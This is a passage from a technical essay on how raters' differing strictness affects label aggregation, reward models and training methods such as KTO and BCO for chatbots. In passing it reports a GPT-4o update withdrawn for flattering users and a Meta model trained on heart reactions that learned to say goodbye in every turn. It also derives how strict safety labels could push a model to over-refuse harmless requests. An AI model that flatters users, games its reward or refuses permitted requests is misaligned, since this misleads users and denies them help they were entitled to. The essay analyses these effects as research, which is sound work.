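A filter based on raw agreement would rank the clicker first and wouldn't separate the strict worker from the coin-tosser. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0 for both the clicker and the coin-tosser, and only 0.19 for the strict worker, so a project that required even moderate agreement would still exclude the strict worker. Checking only accuracy against known answers wouldn't solve the problem either. The noisy worker scores slightly higher than the strict one on accuracy, but their vote weights do distinguish them.

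*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) lists agreement scores among the usual ways of detecting spammers and argues that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. In the example here, filtering out the strict workers would raise the panel's approval rate, even though no one had decided that the lenient standard was right.

### Learning the classifier and the error rates together

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the workers' labels, not the content of the items. Raykar and colleagues combined label estimation with training a classifier, instead of finishing the estimates first. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each item's true label from the workers' votes and the classifier's current prediction, and training the classifier on the new estimates.

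They tested the method on 2,115 suspicious regions from mammograms that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or harmless. They simulated five radiologists, two of them accurate and three not much better than chance. The classifier trained with their method had a 91.3% chance of scoring a randomly chosen cancerous region above a harmless one. Training on majority votes gave 88.2%, and training on the biopsy results gave 91.5%. In another comparison, learning the labels and the classifier together gave 90.5%, and learning them one after the other gave 88.4%.

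These simulated radiologists made errors exactly as the model assumes. In a small test with four real radiologists and 75 lesions on breast MRI scans, the method still beat majority voting (87.9% against 82.8%), but it no longer matched training on the biopsy results (90.9%). The labels it estimated were hardly better than majority votes, separating cancerous from harmless lesions 94.4% of the time against 93.7%.

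For chatbot feedback, the reward model would replace the classifier, and some rater-aware reward models work in a similar way. The method can learn from responses with few labels, or perhaps only one, because the classifier applies what it has learned from similar responses. However, it can also carry over a mistake. If strict workers labelled most of the long responses, the classifier could learn that long responses are bad, and the strict workers would then appear to have ordinary error rates.

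### Difficult items and explicit thresholds

Items also differ in how hard they are to label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), proposed a model called GLAD, in which

P(label is correct) = σ(worker's skill × item's ease)

In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5%, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. According to the paper, good workers outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but the ratio must be the other way round, because otherwise the bad workers would hardly ever outvote the good ones, who were right at least 95% of the time.

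The team also asked Mechanical Turk workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, and majority voting agreed with them on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. In *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), GLAD had the third-highest average accuracy among existing methods, but it took more than three hours to train on 569,000 labels, while majority voting took 3.5 seconds.

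GLAD describes each worker with one number, their skill, so it can't represent someone who makes most of their mistakes in one direction. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), gave each worker a threshold as well. Their model is almost the same as the threshold model used here, except that it uses the normal curve Φ instead of the logistic one:

P(yes) = Φ((x_i − τ_j) / σ_j)

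Here x_i is the position of image i on a line, τ_j is worker j's threshold, and σ_j is the spread of that worker's random errors, so a is about 1.7/σ_j. An image is difficult if it lies near the boundary between the two classes, and different workers can find different images difficult.

To check the estimates, Welinder and colleagues asked 20 workers whether each of 180 blurry ellipses was more vertical than horizontal. They knew the true angles, so they could calculate each worker's sensitivity and threshold directly, as in signal detection theory. The model's estimates, which used only the labels, were close to these values.

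Another test asked 40 workers per image whether they could see a duck. The 240 images showed ducks, geese, grebes (which look like ducks) or no clear bird at all. The model got 75.4% right, majority voting 68.3% and GLAD 60.4%. Answering "no duck" every time would have scored 58.3%. GLAD models skill and difficulty but not thresholds, and in the team's simulations it also did worse than majority voting once workers' thresholds varied widely.

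The model also allows x_i to have several dimensions, which different workers weigh differently. In the duck test, it found three main groups of workers: those who picked out only ducks, those who also accepted grebes, and those who accepted geese as well. The last group said yes most often, which could mean that they were lenient and accepted anything roughly duck-shaped, or that they didn't know what a goose looks like. The labels don't show which, because each group accepted everything the previous one did, and a single scale of duck-likeness with three thresholds would produce much the same pattern.

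In a separate experiment that removed this ambiguity, the team told some workers to sort computer-generated figures by height and others by colour. The model recovered the two groups from the labels. It also identified a few workers whose labels were reversed because the colour instructions were ambiguous.

### When mistakes cluster near the line

Dawid–Skene assumes that a worker is equally likely to misjudge any good response, whether superb or barely acceptable. It also assumes that workers' mistakes are independent once we know the true label. Raykar and colleagues make the same assumptions but acknowledge that neither is quite true. Almost every radiologist recognises advanced cancer, for example, so their mistakes fall on the same difficult cases.

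The threshold model predicts this clustering. Suppose half of the good responses are obvious, with a 98% chance of approval from each of five workers, and half are borderline, with a 60% chance. Bad responses are split the same way, with a 2% chance of approval for the obvious ones and 40% for the borderline ones. Every worker then has a sensitivity and a specificity of 79%. From these averages, Dawid–Skene would predict that all five workers approve 31% of the good responses, but all five would actually approve 49%. Dawid–Skene would also be far too confident about split votes. If four workers approve a response and one rejects it, Dawid–Skene would put the odds that it is good at 53 to 1. The true odds are 4.6 to 1, because most responses that split the panel are borderline.

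Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter looked for this problem in real data. They fitted 18 models to labels from five dentists, who had each judged roughly 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. They then simulated labels from each model and compared them with the real ones. Dawid–Skene reproduced how often each dentist saw decay but predicted too many split votes. Only three models passed both checks, and all three allowed some X-rays to be harder than others.

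Their second data set gave a less clear result. Nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, each labelling only some of about 3,000 pairs. No model reproduced the distribution of votes per pair well. Of the three that matched the workers' individual habits, Dawid–Skene predicted held-out labels best, though only slightly. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter point out that these workers each gave far fewer ratings than the dentists and that more of them were spammers. With so few labels per person, a more realistic model may not be worth its extra parameters.

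A fixed error table also has the disadvantage of describing the worker and the batch together. The strict worker with t = 1 and a = 2 approves 50% of good responses when their quality is 1. If a better chatbot raises their quality to 2, the same worker approves 88%. The worker's threshold and discrimination haven't changed, but the old error table is now wrong. A developer who wants to reuse what they know about a worker should therefore store the threshold and discrimination instead of the error rates. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) instead lets a worker's accuracy depend on the item, since someone may know one part of a subject much better than another.

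All the models so far assume that each item has a single true label, which is open to dispute when the question is whether a response is good. Even where a true label exists, a model's estimate of it is only a proxy. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the proxy labels are 90% accurate. A perfect classifier would agree with 90% of them, but so could a classifier with a true accuracy of 80%, if it shared all the labels' mistakes. A reward model that had learned a strict panel's habits would gain the same unfair advantage when tested against that panel's labels.

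*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each item has a single true label. Ten annotators each judged whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist, and the number each flagged ranged from 379 to 1,575. The model gave each annotator a threshold and a discrimination, and sorted the annotators into groups with separate scales of severity. It found two groups, whose scores for the same comments correlated at 0.60. This suggests that different thresholds on one shared scale do not fully explain the gap in flagging, though ten people are too few to show that any wider population holds two distinct views of racism.

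When labels are only good or bad, elaborate models may be little better than a simple average at estimating what share of people would approve of a response. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then converted the answers to coarser scales. They used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers. With five-point answers, a trained model matched a simple average that leaned towards a prior guess while using about 44% fewer people. With two-point answers, it hardly improved on the average. But everyone in this study answered every question, so differences in strictness could not distort comparisons between questions the way they can distort comparisons between responses when each chatbot user rates different ones.

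## What a model learns from pooled labels

The simplest way to train on good-or-bad labels is to pool them, ignoring who gave each one. The result depends mainly on whether the text of a response predicts who rated it. When strict and lenient raters judge the same mix of responses, their differences act like extra noise. But if strict raters judge one kind of response and lenient raters another, the model learns the raters' severity as though it were a property of the responses.

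### Raters who judge the same mix of responses

Suppose a company sends each response to a rater chosen at random. The raters' thresholds follow a normal curve with mean t̄ and variance v, and each rater's impression of a response has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One rater approves with probability Φ(q − t). Across the whole pool, the spread in thresholds adds to the error:

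P(good) = Φ((q − t̄) / √(1 + v))

Better responses still get more approvals, whatever the distribution of thresholds, because every rater is more likely to approve a better response. But pooling shrinks the differences in approval rates. With v = 1 the divisor is √2, so the pool responds to quality like one rater with 0.71 times the discrimination. A response one unit above the average threshold is approved 76% of the time, while a single rater with the average threshold would approve it 84% of the time. Telling two middling responses apart therefore takes about twice as many labels.

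The spread among real raters may be smaller. In PRISM, Raj estimates the standard deviation of raters' offsets at 10.8 points and the scatter of individual scores at 23.5 points. This gives v = 0.21 and a factor of 0.91. Some of the scatter is the reward model's error, so the true factor is probably lower.

To see what a compressed reward does to behaviour, we need the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from its standard form, which in the notation used here is

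π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training depends only on the ratio of the reward r to the penalty β, so multiplying every reward by 0.71 has the same effect as raising β by 41%. If the quality of the starting model's responses follows a normal curve, training then improves average quality by 29% less. A developer who chooses β by checking the trained model's responses would compensate for this without learning the cause. Compression doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, because the choice depends only on how the rewards rank the responses.

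Uneven compression is harder to fix. If raters share a threshold for factual answers (v = 0) but have widely varying thresholds for jokes (v = 3), rewards for jokes shrink by half while rewards for factual answers stay the same. No single β suits both, so the policy learns less about jokes than it could have from these raters.

The same improvement in quality can also earn different rewards at different points on the quality scale. Suppose half the raters have t = −3, half have t = 3, and all have a = 2. Raising a response's quality from −1 to 1 moves its approval rate only from 49% to 51%, because its quality stays above one group's threshold and below the other's. Raising it from 2 to 4 moves the rate from 56% to 94%. Both changes raise quality by 2, but training on the pooled labels rewards the second far more. All these effects on the policy are derived from the threshold model, not measured.

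### Severity that follows the kind of response

Now suppose that different kinds of response go to different raters. If all the raters of one kind have the same threshold t, the pooled labels reveal only q − t for that kind, not q or t separately. A reward model can learn the differences in t whenever they correlate with something in the text, such as the topic, the language or the style of a particular model version.

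Adding a constant h(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the best policy in the formula above unchanged, because the policy chooses between responses to the same prompt and its probabilities must add up to one. Ethayarajh and colleagues restate this known result in their paper on KTO. For example, if people who ask medical questions are strict, and the reward model scores every answer to a medical question one unit lower, the best policy stays the same.

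Rater severity does harm when it correlates with a feature that varies between possible responses to the same prompt. If medical users are strict raters, a reward model trained on their labels might learn that clinical vocabulary is bad, and then score the vaguer of two answers about a headache higher. If German-speaking raters are strict, the model might learn that German text is bad. This would have little effect on prompts that call for a German response, but it would favour English responses when a user mixes the two languages.

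Differences between model versions are more likely to cause trouble, because developers often combine feedback from several versions. Suppose a new version writes in a new style that is half a unit better, but its raters have come to expect more and are one unit stricter. The pooled reward would then be half a unit lower for the new style than for the old one. If the policy starts by using each style half the time and β is 0.5, correct rewards would raise the new style's share to 73%, while the pooled rewards would cut it to 27%.

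Shapira and colleagues derived a general rule for such changes. When training pressure is weak, the change in how often a policy does something is approximately

share × (1 − share) × (gap in average reward) / β

where the share is how often the starting model does it, and the gap is between responses that do it and responses that don't. They wrote the rule to explain sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but it holds for any yes-or-no property of a response. The product of the shares is close to zero for anything the starting model almost never or almost always does, so a wrong reward has the most effect on habits that are still undecided. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, gaps that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested. This is evidence for the step from a tilted reward to changed behaviour. The step from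 raters' severity to a tilted reward remains a derivation.

Shared working conditions could produce the same tilt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if stress affects raters' preferences, the effect could carry over into the reward model and grow during policy training. With good-or-bad labels, stress that made every rater stricter about everything by the same amount would change only the constant. Stress would matter if, for example, raters judged responses about self-harm during their most distressing work shifts.

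### Cross-entropy and KTO

The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, determines what a model does with an approval rate. The usual choice for a reward model is binary cross-entropy. It treats σ(r) as the predicted chance of approval and charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label that the rater chose. If a share p of raters approve a response, its average loss is

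−p · log σ(r) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(r))

The loss is smallest when σ(r) = p, so the learned reward approaches log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the approval rate. In the earlier two-rater example, the lopsided assignment would give the better response a reward of −0.5 and the worse one 1.

KTO, the method for training directly on desirable and undesirable responses, has no separate reward model. It treats the policy's own change as an implied reward,

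r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The loss for one label is then

- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the rater approved
- λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the rater rejected

λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable examples, and both are 1 by default. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting model, so the method judges each response's implied reward against the policy's overall drift. KTO's β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the implied reward moves away from z₀. In practice the program estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch, and replaces a negative estimate with zero. Training treats z₀ as fixed at each step, which makes the effect of disagreement easy to work out.

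Take a response that a share p of raters approve, and write u for β(r − z₀). Since 1 − σ(−u) = σ(u), its average loss is

pλ_D + [(1 − p)λ_U − pλ_D] · σ(u)

If the bracket is negative, the loss falls as u rises, so training makes the response more likely. If it is positive, training makes the response less likely. The bracket is negative when

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

With equal weights, KTO promotes whatever a majority of its raters approve. If raters are precise, a majority approves every response that exceeds the median rater's threshold, so the effective threshold is the median rater's. The same is true of noisy raters if their thresholds are spread symmetrically. If noisy raters' thresholds are skewed, the effective threshold moves from the median towards the average.

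The next table compares the two losses. "Push" is pλ_D − (1 − p)λ_U, which gives the direction and relative strength of KTO's update at the same value of u.

| Raters who approve | Cross-entropy reward | KTO push, λ_D = λ_U = 1 | KTO push, λ_D = 1, λ_U = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 60% | 0.4 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 38% | −0.5 | −0.24 | −2.10 |

Cross-entropy stops changing a response's reward once it reaches a target value. KTO keeps pushing u in one direction. The push weakens as u moves far from zero, but no value of u balances the approvals against the rejections. This makes KTO sensitive to small changes in a divided panel. Suppose 51% of raters are strict (t = 1), 49% are lenient (t = −1), and all are very precise. With equal weights, KTO pushes down every response between the two thresholds. If 2% of the raters change from strict to lenient, it pushes all of those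 responses up. The same change would move their cross-entropy reward only from −0.04 to 0.04.

If a uniformly strict panel lowers every reward model score by the same amount, the policy doesn't change. But under KTO, such a panel can lower the probability of every labelled response to a prompt, including the best, and shift that probability to unlabelled responses, which could be better or worse.

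Ethayarajh and colleagues' analysis of contradictory feedback is consistent with the 50% bar. They considered a prompt with two responses, where a majority p prefers the first and the rest prefer the second. KTO splits each comparison into a desirable and an undesirable example, so the first response has an approval share of p and the second has 1 − p. They proved that, with equal weights, the update makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other.

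They contrasted this with DPO, a widely used method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. DPO's best policy multiplies the starting odds of the majority's choice by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), so the minority's choice can remain more likely if the starting model strongly favoured it. With p = 60% and β = 0.1, the minority's choice would have to start out more than about 58 times as likely as the majority's.

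In that proof, the two approval shares always add up to 100%, so exactly one response meets the threshold. With real absolute feedback, a lenient panel might approve both responses and a strict panel might reject both. The theorem doesn't cover either case.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest that KTO is robust to mislabelled data. The size of each update contains the factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which approaches zero when the implied reward is extreme. If the policy has already made a response much more likely, a stray rejection therefore has little effect. But this doesn't discount strict raters, because the factor depends on the response and not on the label. It shrinks the updates from approvals and rejections of that response equally, so the 50% bar doesn't change.

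### Moving KTO's bar

Developers have some control over the bar through the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. At a ratio of 1, the bar equals the overall approval rate in the data, so training promotes responses that are approved more often than average. If 80% of labels are approvals, a ratio of 1 sets the bar at 80% and gives the weights in the table's last column. In one test, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set λ_D to 13.33, which puts the bar at 7%. The resulting model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the data.

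Balancing the weights corrects for a panel that is strict or lenient as a whole. It doesn't help when strictness varies within the data, because the same threshold still applies to every response. Answers to strict users' questions would mostly fall below that threshold, and answers to lenient users' questions would mostly be above it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the effect of changing the weights by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a data set of AI-scored responses, with λ_U fixed at 1. The bar in the second column follows from the formula above, and the scores are for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH).

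| λ_D | Bar | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 43% | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 33% | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The data came from comparisons split into single examples, so half the examples were desirable, and both scores were highest when the bar was set at that rate. A coding test showed no such pattern, and small differences between single training runs mean little. Still, the drop in BBH from 52.6 to 30.5 shows that the balance between approvals and rejections can greatly affect what a model can do after training.

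The balance can also affect some skills much more than others. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with a variant of KTO. Raising the weight on failing programs from 1 to 2.5, which moves the bar from 50% to 71%, cut the share of LiveCodeBench problems the model solved from 12.7% to 4.9%. Scores on the other benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

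Lowering p, as a stricter panel does, has the same kind of effect on the bracket as raising the bar by increasing λ_U: more responses fall below the bar. These experiments are therefore indirect evidence that a panel's overall severity could change a KTO-trained model's behaviour, but they provide no evidence about differences between the panel's members.

### Baselines that ignore the rater

KTO subtracts a reference point, z₀, but this can't remove a rater's threshold, because z₀ depends only on the two models' probabilities and would be the same whoever had given the labels. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces z₀ with the average implied reward in each batch, which has the same limitation.

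Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed another baseline. Their method, BCO, applies cross-entropy to the policy's implied reward, and they proved that the resulting loss is always larger than DPO's loss on the same pairs. Making it small therefore makes DPO's loss small too, even though no rater has compared anything. The gap between the two losses grows with

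e^(−(r_w − δ)) + e^(r_l − δ)

where r_w and r_l are the implied rewards of a good and a bad response, and δ is a constant that BCO subtracts from every reward. The gap is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. For rewards of 3 and 1, for example, the expression is 2.77 without a shift and 0.74 with δ = 2. BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average reward of all thumbs-up responses and that of all thumbs-down responses, and updates it as training goes on.

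In Jung and colleagues' tests on two data sets and two models, with GPT-4 as the judge, cross-entropy without the shift did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved it considerably, enough to beat DPO in two of the four combinations. Ethayarajh and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing KTO's loss with a logarithmic one, close to cross-entropy, lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. Both results could be right, because Ethayarajh and colleagues kept z₀ as the baseline and measured mathematics and reasoning, while Jung and colleagues measured a judge's preferences.

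As with KTO, δ is the same for every rater. It would cancel differences in severity only if it were higher for strict raters and lower for lenient ones. An approval from a lenient rater would then raise the reward less than an approval from a strict one.

BCO has a second component that could remove some severity, although Jung and colleagues designed it for another purpose. They were concerned that a chatbot that writes well but codes badly would collect its thumbs-up on writing prompts and its thumbs-down on coding prompts. BCO therefore trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the feedback will be positive. If the predicted chance is s, each thumbs-down on that prompt gets a weight of s / (1 − s). Apart from a constant, the reward then settles at

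log(p / (1 − p)) − log(s / (1 − s))

With the weights, a response's score is its log-odds of approval minus the usual log-odds for such prompts. Suppose typical answers have quality q = 0 in both subjects, but coding users are strict (threshold t = 1) and writing users are lenient (t = −1). The classifier would learn approval rates of 27% for coding and 73% for writing. If a response has q = 0.5, coding users approve it 38% of the time and writing users 82%, so plain cross-entropy would give it a score of −0.5 in coding and 1.5 in writing. The weighted score is 0.5 in both.

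The method can't distinguish strict users from poor answers as the cause of a low approval rate for coding, but it doesn't need to when choosing between answers to the same prompt. It would fail where severity depends on the response instead of the prompt, as with the new model version whose raters had come to expect more. Jung and colleagues' experiments don't test the method against differences in severity, because they applied a single threshold to all of UltraFeedback to make their thumbs-up labels. A helpfulness score of 5 counted as good and anything lower as bad.

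### Users who vote only when moved

Pooled clicks from users have a further complication, which is that most users never click. Suppose a user who approves of a response clicks thumbs-up with probability c₊, and a user who disapproves clicks thumbs-down with probability c₋. Among the clicks, the log-odds of approval are

log(p / (1 − p)) + log(c₊ / c₋)

If the ratio c₊/c₋ is the same for all responses, the extra term is a constant, which a reward model can absorb. KTO's approval threshold, however, depends on the ratio. If unhappy users are three times as likely to click as happy ones, KTO with equal weights promotes a response only when more than 75% of all users approve of it. If the ratio varies between kinds of response, training treats that variation as a difference in quality.

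Users who click only when they feel strongly can also make a response look better or worse than it is. Suppose someone with a = 1 clicks only when their impression is at least 2 units above or below their threshold. If they always voted, 73% of their votes on a response one unit above the threshold would be positive, but when they click selectively, 85% of their clicks on it are positive. This stretches the differences between responses, which works against the compression from pooling. However, middling responses get few clicks. This person clicks 24% of the time on a response exactly at the threshold and 74% of the time on one three units above it.

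Pooling the labels also weights each user's standard by how many times they click, so a user who clicks a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of one who clicks once.

Some feedback has no negative option at all. Users copy an answer, share it or attach a heart, and otherwise do nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the chance of seeing such a reaction as

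P(reaction) = P(user likes the response) × P(user acts on it)

People who like a factual answer may well copy it into a document, but hardly anyone copies small talk, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treats not copying a response as disapproval would learn that factual answers are better than conversation.

The method estimates both factors. It starts with a guess about each, uses these guesses to calculate the probability that a silent user liked the response, retrains both estimates on those probabilities, and repeats. This resembles the Dawid–Skene method for crowd workers, with responses in place of workers.

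To test the method, they took three data sets with known ratings, converted the ratings to good or bad, and simulated which good responses would draw a reaction. Reward models that counted silence as disapproval explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels, while those trained with their method explained 31%, 52% and 79%. They then used reward models trained on the third data set, which concerns safety, to train two language models. For one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using their reward model instead of the one that counted silence as disapproval raised the score on a test of resistance to harmful requests from 0.84 to 0.93.

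This is a measured effect of selective feedback on a trained model's behaviour, but the users were simulated, and real feedback may be harder to work with. The two factors are interchangeable in the equation, so the data determine only their product. Telling which factor is liking and which is acting requires information beyond the data. Wang and colleagues' proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method's estimates of who silently liked a response are correct.

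### Love reactions and thumbs-up clicks

In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model with cross-entropy on Love reactions to a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot. Users give these reactions selectively. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team raised the share of messages with a Love reaction to 10% in the training data. By the formula for cross-entropy, this adds about 4.7 to every reward and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

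The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions among live users. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
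|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose 28%, from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The tone became more cheerful. Both versions trained for Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In some conversations, such as when the user had typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye in every turn.

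The cause was in the training data, where users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the equation for reactions, doubling the chance that a satisfied user acts has the same effect as doubling the share of users who are satisfied, so the reward model couldn't distinguish a better message from one sent when people tend to give hearts.

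The team also tried to correct the reward model's bias against valid refusals by using a small safety classifier to filter such cases out of the training data. This reduced the bias only slightly, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both Love-trained versions.

In threshold terms, users set a lower bar for pressing the heart at the end of a conversation and a higher one after a refusal. These changes could occur within every user, so adjusting for each user's average threshold might not have prevented the goodbyes. Han and colleagues didn't compare their reward model with one that allowed for differences between users, so their results don't show how much those differences contributed.

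In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Its early assessment blamed a combination of changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed, let alone users' different thresholds. Pooled clicks could reward flattery because most users approve of it, because users who enjoy it click more often, or because a flattered user is readier to click. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need each user's clicks over many responses, including responses that didn't flatter them.

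### Experiments with noisy and strict labels

Researchers often test training methods by deliberately corrupting the labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, both report experiments that randomly reversed up to 40% of pairwise preferences. These tests use comparisons instead of good-or-bad labels, but randomly reversing good-or-bad labels would not imitate strict raters well either.

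Suppose we reverse 20% of good-or-bad labels at random. An approval rate of 90% becomes 74%, and one of 60% becomes 56%. Both rates move towards 50% but don't cross it, so KTO with equal weights still pushes each response in the same direction as before. Strict raters only turn approvals into rejections. If they do this to 40% of approvals, the original rates become 54% and 36%, and KTO now pushes down the response that started at 60%. A method that handles random reversals could therefore still fail with strict raters.

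Nechnech and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of strict labels in KTO-style training. Their method splits each program into functions and labels each one as passing or failing, normally by running tests. In one experiment, they instead had an AI grader, GPT-5.4 mini, predict the test results. The grader was strict, agreeing with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones.

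According to the formula for KTO's push, a model should learn almost nothing from correct code labeled by such a grader. With labels from the tests, every passing function has a push of +1 and every failing one has a push of −1. With the grader's labels, the pushes would be +0.04 for passing functions and −0.88 for failing ones if its mistakes were spread evenly.

The model trained on the grader's labels did worse on the hardest benchmarks. Its success rate fell from 12.8% to 9.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench. Both results were also below those of ordinary KTO, which used no labels for individual functions (11.5% and 11.6%). However, the drop on BigCodeBench Hard was only about five of 148 tasks, and scores on easier benchmarks changed little. The grader was also inaccurate, not just strict. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.6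 and a criterion (c) of +0.75, and a grader with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion would have made mistakes too. Training on labels from such a grader would show how much of the decline came from strictness.

Strict safety labels could plausibly teach a language model to refuse too much, but in the threshold model this depends on the loss. Suppose that, for a harmless request that sounds alarming, a helpful answer has q = 1 on a scale of safety and a refusal has q = 4, and that all raters have a = 1.

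| Panel | Answer judged safe | Refusal judged safe | Gap in cross-entropy reward | KTO with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (t = 0) | 73% | 98% | 3 | Pushes both up |
| Strict (t = 2) | 27% | 88% | 3 | Pushes the answer down and the refusal up |

Under cross-entropy, a reward for helpfulness has to outweigh the same advantage for the refusal with either panel, so a uniformly strict panel wouldn't make the model refuse more. A strict panel would have that effect under KTO, because it approves the answer less than 50% of the time. Cross-entropy would also make the model refuse more if strict raters judged mostly answers and lenient raters mostly refusals. These predictions are derived, but the closest measured result, the Love model's lower scores for valid refusals, goes the other way and comes from users' lack of warmth towards refusals, not from strict safety raters.

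Researchers could test the whole chain directly with fairly modest resources. They would take responses of known quality, simulate raters with different thresholds, and train two policies, one on labels from randomly assigned raters and the other on labels from raters whose severity depends on the style of the response. If the derivations here are right, the first policy would differ from one trained on a single rater's labels mainly in how far it moved from the starting model. The second would also learn to prefer the style that the lenient raters judged.

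## Corrections that cancel a rater's threshold

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can often remove the rater's threshold without estimating it. The oldest way is to subtract each rater's average score from all of that rater's scores. Standardising also divides the result by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, to correct for raters who use a wider or narrower range of the scale.

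### Subtracting the average

Recommender systems, which use people's ratings to suggest films or products, have long made such adjustments. In *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, Bell and Koren first removed "global effects", such as a user's habit of rating everything highly, to make ratings more comparable. A 1998 method for finding users with similar tastes skipped this step, and GroupLens' *Similarity functions for user-user collaborative filtering* suggests that this may be why it performed worse than later methods.

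The method's weakness is that a rater's average depends on which responses they rated as well as how strict they are. If each score is the response's quality plus the rater's offset, subtracting the rater's average removes both the offset and the average quality of that rater's batch. In the next example, both raters have a = 1 and t = 0, but Rater 1 happened to receive poorer responses.

| Rater | Response | Approval rate | After subtracting the rater's average |
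|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Poor (q = −2) | 12% | −19 points |
| Rater 1 | Middling (q = 0) | 50% | +19 points |
| Rater 2 | Middling (q = 0) | 50% | −19 points |
| Rater 2 | Good (q = 2) | 88% | +19 points |

The raw approval rates were correct, but the adjustment treats Rater 1 as strict and Rater 2 as lenient. It therefore gives a middling response from the first batch the same score as a good response from the second.

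If we ignore noise, subtracting each rater's average score helps when raters' thresholds vary more than the average quality of their batches. Random assignment makes this likely. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and each rater gets ten responses at random, the batch averages have a standard deviation of 0.32, less than half the spread in thresholds that the PRISM scores imply. Chatbot users choose their own prompts, so the average quality of their batches can vary much more. If a user has rated only one response, the adjusted score is always zero.

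Conference organisers have the same problem, because each reviewer sees only a few papers. John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful" (Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*).

Standardising is also sensitive to unusual items. Suppose an annotator scores three translations 60, 70 and 80. The 60 is 1.2 standard deviations below the annotator's average. If the annotator also gives a terrible translation 0, the same 60 is 0.2 standard deviations above the average. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) reports simulations based on real data from WMT, an annual evaluation of translation systems. In these simulations, including very good or very bad systems could change the rankings.

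Having all raters score the same items avoids differences between batches. WMT collected such data in 2022, but *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* shows that small features of the interface can still affect how annotators behave. A rater's average from one version of an interface may therefore be the wrong one to subtract from their scores in another.

### Pairs of labels from one rater

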